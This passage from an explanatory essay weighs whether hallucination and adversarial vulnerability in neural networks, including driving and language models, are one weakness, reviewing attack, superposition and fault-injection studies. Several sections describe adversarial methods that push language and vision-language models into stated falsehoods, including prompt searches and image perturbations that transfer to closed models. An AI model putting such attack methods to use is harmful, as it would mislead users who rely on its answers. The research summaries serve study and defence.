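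The problem with this reply is that it makes the separation depend on D, which can change. If printed patterns become a common prank, cars will encounter them in ordinary traffic, and the failures they cause will start to count toward average-case error even though the model hasn't changed. The reply also doesn't explain why the same image can fool a model whether sunlight or a printer produced it. Average-case and worst-case error can differ a great deal and still measure the same defect.

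## The view that they are one weakness

People who see hallucination and adversarial vulnerability as one weakness argue that both come from a single error set, which contains every image on which a driving model fails, including those no camera has recorded yet. An attack succeeds when someone alters an image so that it falls in this set, but ordinary traffic can also produce such an image, and the model then makes a false report without any attack. On this view, a hallucination is an adversarial example that nobody had to search for.

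This explains why sunlight and a printed pattern on the signpost can fool the model in the same way. It is also compatible with a large gap between average-case and worst-case error. R_avg is the share of ordinary images inside the error set, and R_adv is the share inside it or within ε of it. A set can contain very few ordinary images and still lie within ε of nearly all of them. But the idea is useful only if errors of one kind help predict errors of the other.

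### An early statement of the view

*LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of this view. It contains a mathematical argument about attention and an experiment on two open chatbots.

The mathematics starts from the fact that attention outputs a weighted average of values. Let eⱼ be the embedding of token j, which is the vector that represents it before attention. Let W be the matrix that turns an embedding into a value, and Aᵢⱼ the weight that position i gives to token j. The output at position i is

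oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W eⱼ

Now choose any token t and move every embedding onto that of t, by adding e_t − eⱼ to each eⱼ. Every term in the sum then contains the same value, and the output becomes

oᵢ = W e_t · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = W e_t

The last step works because attention weights always add up to 1. Yao and colleagues conclude that a suitable change to the input can make a language model give any response, rational or irrational.

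The algebra is correct, but it proves much less than that, because the change replaces the whole input. If the input was "the crossing is clear" and t is the token "pedestrian", the new input is just "pedestrian" repeated four times, so attention unsurprisingly returns the value of "pedestrian". Adversarial examples are puzzling because the change is small, and the theorem doesn't address small changes. The theorem also covers only a single attention operation, while a real model has many layers with other computations between them.

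Yao and colleagues did test a whole model, Vicuna-7B. By adjusting the embeddings of a random prompt, they could make it output 99.86% of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. This experiment also began with a random prompt, so it doesn't show that a slight change to a sensible question would have the same effect.

Their main experiment comes closer to a normal attack. They collected common-knowledge questions, wrote a false answer to each, and searched for prompts that would make a model give that answer. Human judges decided whether the reply matched the planned falsehood. When the search replaced some tokens of the original question, it succeeded for 92.31% of the questions on Vicuna-7B and 53.85% on LLaMA2-7B-chat. When it started from random tokens and produced prompts that are meaningless to people, it succeeded for 80.77% on Vicuna and 30.77% on LLaMA2. These four percentages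 are consistent with a test of only 26 questions, with 24, 14, 21 and 8 successes. Longer nonsense prompts worked better. On LLaMA2, their success rate rose from 23.08% with 10 tokens to 65.38% with 30.

Vicuna dated the start of the Second World War to September 1, 2022, and named Barry Diller as the founder of Apple. But the search had put the word "Barry" into the question about Apple, and part of Napoleon's name into a question about Abraham Lincoln, so these prompts work partly as leading questions. They are also so garbled that a person might struggle to understand the question. LLaMA2 sometimes corrected itself immediately. After naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*, it added that Shakespeare, not Dickens, had written it.

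The definition of hallucination is a bigger problem. Yao and colleagues count any output that is not in the set of truths as a hallucination, whatever the input was. An attack that makes a model state a falsehood therefore causes a hallucination by definition. Showing that attacks can cause hallucinations also doesn't show what causes the ones that occur without an attack. For example, the paper reports that LLaMA2, before any attack, answered that the South Pole lies at zero degrees latitude and divides the Northern and Southern Hemispheres, and neither the theorem nor the attack explains that answer.

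### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make a better argument because they reason in the opposite direction, starting from errors that occur without an attacker and inferring that an attacker must be able to find others nearby. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already proved a link between error rate and distance to the nearest error for a simple artificial dataset.

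Take an image that a model classifies correctly and add Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount. The standard deviation σ gives the typical size of these shifts. Let μ be the share of noisy copies on which the model fails, and suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary then matters, and this part is a single random number that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The distance d to the boundary must therefore be

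d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the draws below it. For an error rate of 1%, that point is −2.33. With σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the boundary is about 0.23 away.

The noise itself is far longer than that. In the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image, random shifts of size 0.1 add up to a length of about

0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39

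So a typical noisy copy is 39 away from the original, while the nearest error is 0.23 away, almost 170 times closer. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by about 0.15 of one brightness step. A person would see the noise clearly but could not see the smaller change.

Random noise will almost never produce that smaller change, but it can still cause errors by reaching the same error region at a point further from the original input. An attacker looks for the nearest point in that region.

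Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for image classifiers trained on photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, the classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 away, and the attack found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one much closer, at 0.024, so the formula gives the scale of the distance rather than an exact figure.

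They also use a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary. If a model fails on a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. No shape with the same error rate keeps errors further from the typical copy than a flat boundary does. The theorem applies only to distances from the noisy copies, so the evidence for the clean photograph comes from the measurements.

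They found perhaps the best example of this view by accident. One of their classifiers was right on 57% of images with heavy noise, but on only 10% in the public release of the same test, which consists of compressed JPEG files. It labeled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterward, though a person can hardly tell the two versions apart. Nobody chose the compression to fool a classifier, but the failure otherwise has everything that people find strange about adversarial examples.

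One limit of the argument is that it does not work in reverse. Errors in noise are a sign that attacks exist, but a carmaker that finds no errors in noise has not shown that its model is safe from attacks. In the linear pedestrian score described earlier, where every weight has a size of 0.001 and a false report requires a rise of 1, the boundary is about 2.6 away. Noise with σ = 0.1 would have to move the image 26 standard deviations toward the boundary, which never happens in practice, but an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can move it 6.1 in that direction.

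A second limit, which matters more for driving, is that Gaussian noise is a poor stand-in for weather. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images and training on attacked images each made their models better at handling most kinds of image damage, but worse in fog and at low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, the model trained on attacked images was right 55% of the time and the ordinary one 85%. They also describe a digit classifier that became robust to small attacks but no better at handling noise. If all these errors belong to one weakness, reducing one kind of error can still leave another unchanged or make it worse. These models were also convolutional image classifiers, which choose a label and don't generate text.

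### Hallucination on demand

Since then, researchers have deliberately induced hallucinations in models that describe images or answer questions about documents. These studies can show whether the false outputs caused by an attack resemble those that models produce without one.

A hallucination and the result of an adversarial attack can look exactly the same. In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 518 images from POPE, a yes-or-no test of object hallucination, to ask four open vision-language models whether an object was in an image. The object was always there. Without an attack, the models answered no in 0.34% to 6.69% of cases. Under a white-box attack with a budget of 4/255, they answered no in 98.97% to 100%. The corresponding error in a driving model would be missing a pedestrian.

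These figures can be used to argue for or against a single weakness. The attack caused a kind of false denial that the models also produced, though rarely, without it. But the models' ordinary error rates differed by a factor of almost 20, while their error rates under attack were nearly equal, so the ordinary rate was not a useful guide to the rate under attack. The altered images also worked poorly on models with a different design. If the attack exploited a weakness that comes from the data all such models learn from, one might expect the images to work better on them.

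Attacks that only reword a question are closer to ordinary use. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, gave models a question and a text to base the answer on. The attacker could rephrase only the question, and a language model judge had to confirm that the original and reworded questions implied each other. In tests on five open and five closed models, rewording made the answers much less faithful to the text, by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini.

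The garbled prompts of Yao and colleagues would stand out in any log, but an honest user might easily type one of these rewordings as an ordinary question. The rewordings are about the closest the evidence comes to adversarial examples that nobody had to search for. However, one of the methods explicitly used ambiguity and subtle hints to vary the questions, so some of the new versions may be harder than the originals, even if the judge accepted them as equivalent.

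The view would be stronger still if an attack worked through a mechanism that is also present in ordinary hallucination. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, looked for such a mechanism in attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a very large share of the attention from later tokens. Many are commas or articles with little meaning of their own. In ordinary image descriptions, the researchers found that the text tended to match the picture before a sink and match it less well afterward, where hallucinations tended to appear. They trace this to training examples in which a description of the picture gives way to summaries and loose associations. A model that learns this pattern will keep adding detail after it has described everything it can detect in the picture.

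They then altered images so that more sinks formed. The models produced up to 10.90% more hallucinated sentences and 12.74% more hallucinated words, and the attack also worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, whose internals the researchers could not see. This increase is modest next to the near-total success on POPE, but it is more interesting for the question of whether the two failures are one. The POPE images were made to force a particular answer, while this attack only strengthened a tendency the models already had, and it transferred to other models.

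Medical imaging has stakes similar to those of driving. A magnetic resonance scanner often records incomplete data to save time, and a neural network fills in the rest. Such networks have added a groove to an image of a brain and removed signs of a torn meniscus from an image of a knee. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) made tiny changes to the raw data that caused two networks, UNet and VarNet, to draw a short white line in the middle of the finished image. The original and altered inputs looked identical, and standard measures of image quality could not distinguish the false reconstructions from the sound ones.

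Buğday and colleagues suggest that this fragility may partly explain why hallucinations occur, and that noise alone can easily cause them. The first claim is plausible, but an attack alone is not enough evidence for the second. A pattern found by a search may look like noise even though real noise would never produce it, as the calculation with aligned and random pixel changes shows. The argument of Ford and colleagues would connect the attack to real noise if random noise of realistic strength caused false details at a measurable rate. UNet and VarNet are also not transformers, so the study supports a claim about neural networks in general more than one about driving models.

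Some hallucinations have no nearby input that the model handles correctly. An adversarial example normally has one, the input that the attacker started from. A shadow that a model mistakes for a pedestrian probably has one too, because the mistake may disappear if the camera moves a little. So do the errors that Simhi and colleagues collected, since the models had answered correctly when asked directly. But if a model never learned Adam Kalai's birthday, no rewording of the question will reliably produce the right date. Similarly, when models described missing photographs, there was no image that could be changed to correct the error.

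The claim that hallucinations are adversarial examples that nobody searched for therefore holds for errors at the edge of what a model can do, but not for errors that come from missing knowledge or missing input. An engineer could often tell which kind of error a driving model has made. After a case of phantom braking, the engineer can replay the recording with slight changes and see whether the hallucinated pedestrian disappears. If it remains through every change, the model probably hasn't learned enough about that kind of scene.

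### Many concepts in few directions

If hallucination and adversarial vulnerability are one weakness, something inside the models should explain both. One proposed explanation is superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they can represent separately.

Researchers often assume that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. Such a vector is then a sum

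h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_k f_k + b

in which fᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other. But most features are absent from most images, so a network can store many more than n of them if it lets their directions overlap a little. The price is interference. A feature i that is present with strength aᵢ also adds aᵢ times the overlap of fᵢ and fⱼ to the reading for feature j. Networks can learn a threshold that suppresses these small false readings.

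Suppose the direction for "pedestrian" overlaps by 0.05 with the directions for many other features, and the network ignores readings below 0.3. Four of those features at full strength produce a reading of only 0.2, which the network ignores. An attacker who raises 40 of them to half strength gets 40 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.0, and the network registers a pedestrian even though each change was small. The same error could happen by chance. If low sun, wet asphalt and a crowded street together activate seven of these features at full strength, the reading is 0.35, and the car may brake for a pedestrian who isn't there.

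Elhage and colleagues linked this idea to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In the small artificial networks they studied, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other explanations do not involve it.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer caused the networks to pack them more densely, which generally made the networks easier to attack. However, the networks briefly became more robust when features shared a direction in pairs with opposite signs. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse by training networks on attacked inputs, and these networks packed fewer features into each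 dimension. In the examples they examined closely, the networks without this training had about twice as much interference.

Real networks were harder to study because nobody could adjust their superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones, while a one-step attack made almost no difference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between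 Features in Superposition* (2025) also argues, from artificial networks and public image data, that attacks exploit interference.

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Their evidence from small networks is good, but their evidence from ResNet18 is indirect and shows only that changing robustness changes superposition. The arithmetic of superposition implies that a chance combination of features can produce a phantom pedestrian, but their experiments don't show that this happens, because they measured attacks and not hallucinations.

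Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Gorton and Lewis had done their work, raised a challenge in an October 2026 essay. Cammarata argued that most neurons in large language models have a clear meaning, and that much of the field, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that treated positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500.

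Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that using individual neurons gives about as sparse a description of a language model's computation as using the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Commentators disagree about how much this changes. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture, and objected that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose.

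The findings weaken the claim that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, because they remove some of the reasons for believing that networks pack unrelated concepts together so densely. But they don't refute it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can have several meanings without superposition. Superposition can also occur when each neuron has only one meaning. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, and each layer writes its results into vectors of only 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 of those neurons can write in directions at right angles to one another, so their outputs would have to overlap even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. Cammarata's audit also concerns the main job of a neuron and allows for small offshoots and weak activations, while the kind of attack that Gorton and Lewis describe works by adding up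 many weak effects.

Hallucination and adversarial vulnerability could still be one weakness without superposition, as Cammarata's best-known example suggests. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, which cats' faces and car fronts share with foxes and some flames. Such a neuron has one meaning but can still cause errors in later layers, because a contour that usually belongs to one thing sometimes belongs to another. If a driving model relies in the same way on a narrow upright shape to detect people, either a shadow on a signpost or a sticker can supply that shape.

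## The view that only the effect on the vehicle counts

A planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, often works from a list of nearby vehicles and pedestrians with their positions and speeds. If the list includes a pedestrian who does not exist, the planner will respond as if there were one. The false entry may come from a shadow, a sticker or dirt on the lens, but the planner receives the same data and the car brakes the same way. Some safety engineers therefore define a hallucination in a car by its effect, as any false perception that the planner treats as real, whatever its cause.

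This definition is practical because, after a crash, it is easier to find out what the system detected and what the car then did than to find out the cause, at least if the manufacturer hands over the data. Investigators may never learn whether somebody had tampered with a signpost, and they can rarely reconstruct why a network with billions of parameters made a mistake.

The definition also fits the point of view of people on the roadside. Dillon Angulo survived a 2019 crash in Florida in which a Tesla running Autopilot killed the woman standing with him. At a California Senate hearing in March 2026, he said that the labels "driver assistance" and "autonomous" don't matter when the outcome is the same, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026). A pedestrian has just as little reason to care whether a failure counts as a hallucination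 or an attack.

### Injecting the failure instead of its cause

The most developed version of this view comes from Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. They adapt the psychiatric definition and emphasize that a hallucination has the same force and clarity as a genuine perception. A planner therefore receives a phantom car in the same format as the real cars, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. In one example, an insect landed on a car's rear camera, and the software that assembles the all-round view drew a giant fly that seemed to block the surroundings. Whether an engineer blamed the lens or the software, a planner would have to deal with the same false obstacle.

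Their method is a form of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. Early researchers forced false signals onto the pins of a chip or exposed it to radiation, and later ones used software to disturb processors and memory. For automated cars, tools such as AVFI and Kayotee simulate sensor failures and disturb the input of neural networks. But these tools depend on particular components, so a carmaker that replaces a sensor may need new tests. Nascimento and colleagues instead falsify the information that reaches the planner, which lets them use the same test on cars with different sensors.

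They tried this in a simulator. The automated car starts 250 meters from a one-way street with no traffic lights. On that street, five cars with the right of way start about 270 meters from the intersection and accelerate to 54 kilometers an hour. The automated car's controller predicts when the other cars will occupy the intersection, chooses the nearest gap the car can reach without speeding, and times the car's arrival for the middle of that gap. A run ends when the car gets across, collides, or stops for good because it finds no safe gap.

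Without injected errors, the car's perception is perfect, because the simulator supplies the true position and speed of every vehicle in its field of view. The researchers falsified this information in six ways and varied the details, for example by rotating the camera 5, 10, 20 or 25 degrees to either side. This gave 20 settings. They tested each setting at five probabilities of a false perception, from 1% to 50%, and in both an intermittent and a permanent form, which made 200 conditions with about 50 runs each. After discarding invalid runs, they had 9,661 crossings with injected errors and 8,695 without.

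They measured whether the car collided and, as an indicator of near misses, how close it came to the nearest crossing vehicle. Injection roughly tripled the odds of a collision and cut the average closest distance from 8.62 to 7.02 meters. The odds are the number of crossings with a collision divided by the number without one, so when collisions are rare, tripling the odds nearly triples the number of collisions. The paper reports odds ratios instead of counts, but its standard errors imply that about 1.3% of crossings without injection ended in a collision. The collision counts in this table are estimates based on that rate.

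| False perception | Odds of a collision relative to no injection | Collisions per 1,000 crossings (estimate) | Reduction in closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 | – |
| Missed detection (a real car disappears) | 5.20 | 63 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region (a strip of the view disappears) | 4.92 | 60 | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift (positions rotate, as if the camera had slipped) | 2.52 | 32 | 1.72 m |
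| Phantom (a car that does not exist appears) | 2.23 | 28 | 1.60 m |
| Latency (all information arrives late) | 1.81 | 23 | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift (every car appears displaced) | 1.46, not significant | 19 | 1.52 m |

Losing sight of a car was more dangerous than misplacing one or detecting one that wasn't there. The averages also hide large differences between settings. Rotating the camera to the right by 10, 20 and 25 degrees multiplied the odds of a collision by 4.14, 5.27 and 7.23, while no rotation to the left raised them. A delay of 20 simulation cycles had no significant effect, but a delay of 40 cycles tripled the odds. The paper's abstract singles out latency and drift as dangerous, even though latency had the weakest significant effect and linear drift had no significant effect on collisions.

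The odds of a collision also depended on how often the false perceptions occurred. At probabilities of 1% and 5% the odds did not change significantly, but at 10% they more than doubled and at 50% they were 8.53 times as high. The odds at 1% were below the baseline. The researchers suggest that a little noise may have made the controller more cautious, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Permanent failures multiplied the odds by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34.

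The near-miss figures are less trustworthy than the collision figures. At a probability of 1%, the average closest distance shrank by 1.62 meters, more than the 1.52 meters at 25%. Nascimento and colleagues describe this setting as the probability that a hallucination occurs during a run. If so, 99 of every 100 runs contained no false perception, and the remaining one could not have lowered the average by more than 0.09 meters. If the probability instead applied to each step of a run, most runs would have contained some false perceptions, but it is still strange that making them 25 times as frequent did not bring the cars closer together. Nascimento and colleagues call the result unexpected and suspect that it comes from the scenario they used. Some other difference between the runs with and without injection could also explain part of the drop.

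The absolute numbers are also a poor guide to real traffic. Even with perfect information, the controller crashed in more than one crossing in a hundred, which would make it unfit for any road. All the other cars were on the crossing street, so none could hit the automated car from behind. Rear-end collisions are the main danger of phantom braking, and their absence may be why phantoms rank only fourth in the table. The researchers warn that their findings may not hold for other roads or more sophisticated controllers. The study is good evidence that false perceptions with different causes can be compared on one scale, but the ranking may apply only to this intersection.

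### Half a second late

Latency is a good example of what an effect-based definition can capture. At 50 kilometers an hour a car travels 13.9 meters a second, or about 7 meters in half a second. Suppose a model correctly detects a pedestrian 20 meters ahead, but the planner receives the report half a second late. The pedestrian is now only 13 meters away. With firm braking, at a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared, the car needs

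13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 14 meters

to stop. If the report had arrived immediately, the car would have stopped about 6 meters short of the pedestrian. With the delay, it is still moving at about 11 kilometers an hour when it gets there.

The model made no error in this example. The pedestrian was real, and the distance was right when the camera recorded the image. A test of the model alone would count the detection as correct, although the planner acted on a distance that was no longer correct. The delay might come from an overloaded processor, inefficient software or a slow connection to the sensor.

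Nascimento and colleagues simulated latency by freezing the controller's information for a set number of cycles and then replaying the stored data in order, so the controller kept acting on old information. The crossing cars could travel 7.5 meters in half a second, most of the 8.62 meters that normally separated them from the automated car at the closest point.

### What driving networks share with chatbots

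Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to the US highway safety agency, also uses the word "hallucination" for cars, but for a different reason. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Cummings argues that driving networks and language models fail in similar ways because they work in similar ways. A driving network trained on labeled images guesses what is in front of the car and how to get around it, much as a language model guesses the next word. Because no training set covers every situation, both fail in ways that are hard to predict. A chatbot may change its answer if a user reorders the words of a question, and a car may behave differently on the same stretch of road when the sun is at another angle.

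Two crashes of Cruise robotaxis illustrate the argument. In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped in the middle of a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to turn. The oncoming car hit it. In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. A language model makes a similar mistake when it answers from its training data although the text in its prompt gives a different answer.

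Cummings repeated the argument at the hearing in March 2026, testifying that both self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance hallucinate, and that people will die if California allows self-driving trucks on its highways without dealing with phantom braking. In September, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings added that neural networks are nondeterministic by design, so the same question can produce different answers, and described creativity and unpredictable performance as "two sides of the same coin".

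The point about nondeterminism is the weakest part of the argument. A chatbot's answers vary mainly because its software chooses each token partly at random. Given the same input, the network computes the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. Some driving models also use random numbers, as Alpamayo does when it generates a path, but an ordinary object detector does not. If it mistakes a shadow for a person, it will normally make the same mistake every time it processes that image. Its behavior on the road varies mostly because the images change.

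The 2023 version is more convincing but very general, since a spam filter also guesses from learned statistics. It explains why nobody can list all of a network's failures in advance, but not why a network brakes for one shadow and ignores the next. Cummings's *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* acknowledges that researchers do not agree on why hallucinations occur in either kind of system. It also describes self-driving cars as free of generative AI, "at least for now". The comparison becomes more direct as carmakers adopt models developed from language models.

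### Whether a missed pedestrian is a hallucination

An obvious objection is that the effect-based definition is too broad. Nascimento and colleagues define a hallucination as a perception without a stimulus. Of the six injected failures, only the phantom car clearly fits this definition, and the two that caused the most collisions do not. A missed car is a real object that the model fails to perceive, and a delayed or displaced car is a real object reported with wrong data. Cummings uses "hallucination" only for false detections and discusses missed detections separately.

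One can reasonably reply that a missed pedestrian is a hallucinated stretch of empty road. The controller in the simulation looks for gaps between cars, so when a car disappears from its data, it may find a gap that does not exist and drive into it. The reply is even stronger for a vision-language model, which may output text describing the crossing as clear. But if false absences count as hallucinations, so does nearly every perception error that affects the car, and "perception error" would be a clearer name, though the choice of name doesn't affect the simulation results.

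The name does matter when people compare failure rates. Cummings attributes about twice as many self-driving crashes to false detections as to missed ones, whereas Nascimento and colleagues call missed detections the most frequent failure among the major operators. A company could report a low hallucination rate by leaving out the pedestrians its cars failed to detect. The narrow definition can also be hard to apply. Cummings classes the Cruise bus crash as a missed detection, although the car detected the bus but misjudged where it ended.

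A more serious problem is that a car can perceive everything correctly and still kill someone. Angulo testified that, according to the evidence in court, the Tesla had recognized the stop sign, the end of the drivable road and the pedestrians. But it drove on at about 62 miles an hour. The effect-based definition does not count this as a hallucination, because the car's perception was accurate. But if only the effect on the vehicle counts, it is hard to see why false perceptions should be a separate category.

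The method also needs a point at which perception passes its results to the planner. In a network such as XPENG's VLA 2.0, which turns images directly into driving commands, there may be no list of cars for a tester to falsify. Testers could alter the camera images instead, but then the test would again depend on a particular sensor. They could also test the whole car, as Cummings did by driving cars at an inflatable dummy at 40 miles an hour about 200 times. According to Physics Today, one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. Testing the whole car covers every cause of failure at once, but testers may not be able to tell whether the camera, the model or the brakes failed.

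Another approach is to make the network's perceptions visible. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net, a method from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional that translates a planner's internal reasoning into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist" without changing how the car drives. In tests on a private track, these explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behavior. If the system displayed "close to cyclist" on an empty road, an engineer would have reason to suspect a hallucination, even though the network never produced a list of objects.

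### How likely a failure is and who chooses the moment

An effect alone does not determine a risk. If P(k) is the probability that a false perception of type k occurs during a crossing, the expected number of additional crashes per crossing is roughly

Σ P(k) · [P(crash | k) − P(crash | no false perception)]

Fault injection measures how much each error adds to the risk of a crash. How often each kind of error occurs has to be learned from experience on the road. In the simulation, missed detections added about 50 collisions per 1,000 crossings and phantom detections added about 15. If phantom detections were ten times as common as missed detections in real traffic, and the added risk per occurrence were the same as in the simulation, they would cause three times as many additional crashes.

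People who practice fault injection accept this. They use the technique both to remove faults and to forecast their consequences, and they insist that injected faults be realistic. Nascimento and colleagues themselves conclude that a safety assessment has to consider both the likelihood of a hallucination and the severity of its consequences. By injecting failures, engineers avoid having to wait for them. If a failure occurs at one crossing in ten million, a test fleet would need ten million crossings on average to encounter it once, while a simulator can produce it in every run. Engineers can also study failures before anyone knows what might cause them, and then look first for the causes of the most dangerous ones.

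Attacks are a different problem, because P(k) then depends on someone's decision. If a camera slips by accident, the average over all the tested angles is a sensible estimate, and the odds of a collision rise by a factor of 2.52. An attacker who could choose the angle would choose 25 degrees to the right, where the factor is 7.23, and would wait for heavy traffic. Nascimento and colleagues include hallucinations caused by cyberattacks in their definition, but left them out of their simulations because they regard them as a separate field.

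Fault injection can deal with part of this problem, because the same results can provide an average for accidents and a worst case for attacks. To find dangerous situations, researchers already use software to search for the traffic scenario that brings vehicles closest together. Testers can search through false perceptions in the same way to find the one an attacker would most want the car to have, but this does not show whether any sticker or projection could cause it.

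The cause also affects whether other sensors fail at the same time and what would fix the problem. Cummings emphasizes outcomes but still wants researchers to work out which conditions make hallucinations more likely. Cummings suggests that brighter headlights might help if shadows in tunnels turn out to cause hallucinations. Brighter headlights wouldn't fix a slow processor or a dirty lens, even if all three problems made the car brake at the same spot.

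## Whether they share a cause and a cure

Comparing the causes and cures of hallucination and adversarial vulnerability is one way to test whether they are the same weakness. If they are the same, the conditions that produce one inside a model should also produce the other, and a repair for one should reduce both. If they are separate, a company could fix one and still have the other. Someone who cares only about the effect on the vehicle can accept either result, but still has to know whether the model needs one repair or two.

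### Concepts in pure noise

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, studied what happens inside a transformer when its input contains little or no information. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton and Lewis also used. It rewrites an internal vector x as a list of concept strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero, and then uses the list to build an approximation x̂ of the original. Training lowers the sum

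‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first part penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the use of many concepts, and λ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder learns the concepts without labels, so researchers work out what each one means afterward by checking which images activate it most strongly.

The vision model in the study was CLIP, an encoder that learned to match pictures with their captions. Many vision-language models use a version of it to process images. Suresh and colleagues fed CLIP 1.3 million images of random noise and trained one autoencoder per layer on only the resulting activity. Each autoencoder had 49,152 possible concepts to describe vectors of 768 numbers. The researchers then ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through CLIP to see what activated each concept. Many concepts were coherent, meaning that the 16 photographs that activated them most had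 closely related labels. A smaller number could also be used to change the label CLIP gave a photograph. Adding such a concept's direction to CLIP's activity on 32 unrelated photographs changed the label to that concept's label all 32 times.

Pure noise activates parts of the network that normally respond to recognizable things. This is partly to be expected, because most parts of a trained network respond to such things. An internal activation is also different from a false statement about an image, which CLIP alone does not produce.

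The next experiment scrambled real inputs to varying degrees. The team cut photographs into squares, shuffled them, and used autoencoders trained on normal photographs to count the active concepts. With the smallest squares, 28 pixels wide, the shuffled photographs activated an average of 38 more concepts than the intact ones in the sixth of CLIP's 12 layers. Shuffling text also activated more concepts. When the researchers shuffled single words, a small language model called Pythia activated up to 81 extra concepts. Shuffling larger chunks had less effect.

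Part of this growth could come from the tool, because an autoencoder trained on normal activity may need more concepts to describe unfamiliar activity. But Gorton and Lewis found that a many-step attack also increased the number of active features in an image classifier. Scrambled and attacked inputs may therefore disturb a network in related ways, though the two studies used different networks and changed the inputs differently.

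Suresh and colleagues then linked these concepts to hallucination. They had Gemma 2B, a small open language model, summarize 1,006 articles, and used another model to rate how far each summary departed from its article, from 0 for fully faithful to 1. They then fit a linear model to predict the ratings from the concepts each article had activated in Gemma. With concepts from layer 11, the linear model explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. It also correctly predicted whether a summary would be in the worse half 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Concepts from layer 18 did not help predict the ratings.

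The team also tried to control the errors by setting ten concepts in layer 11 to zero while Gemma processed the article. These were the ten, out of 16,384, that mattered most for the prediction. Among the 252 worst summaries, the average rating fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Any disturbance might have caused some of that drop, because these summaries were chosen for their extreme ratings and had more room to improve than to get worse.

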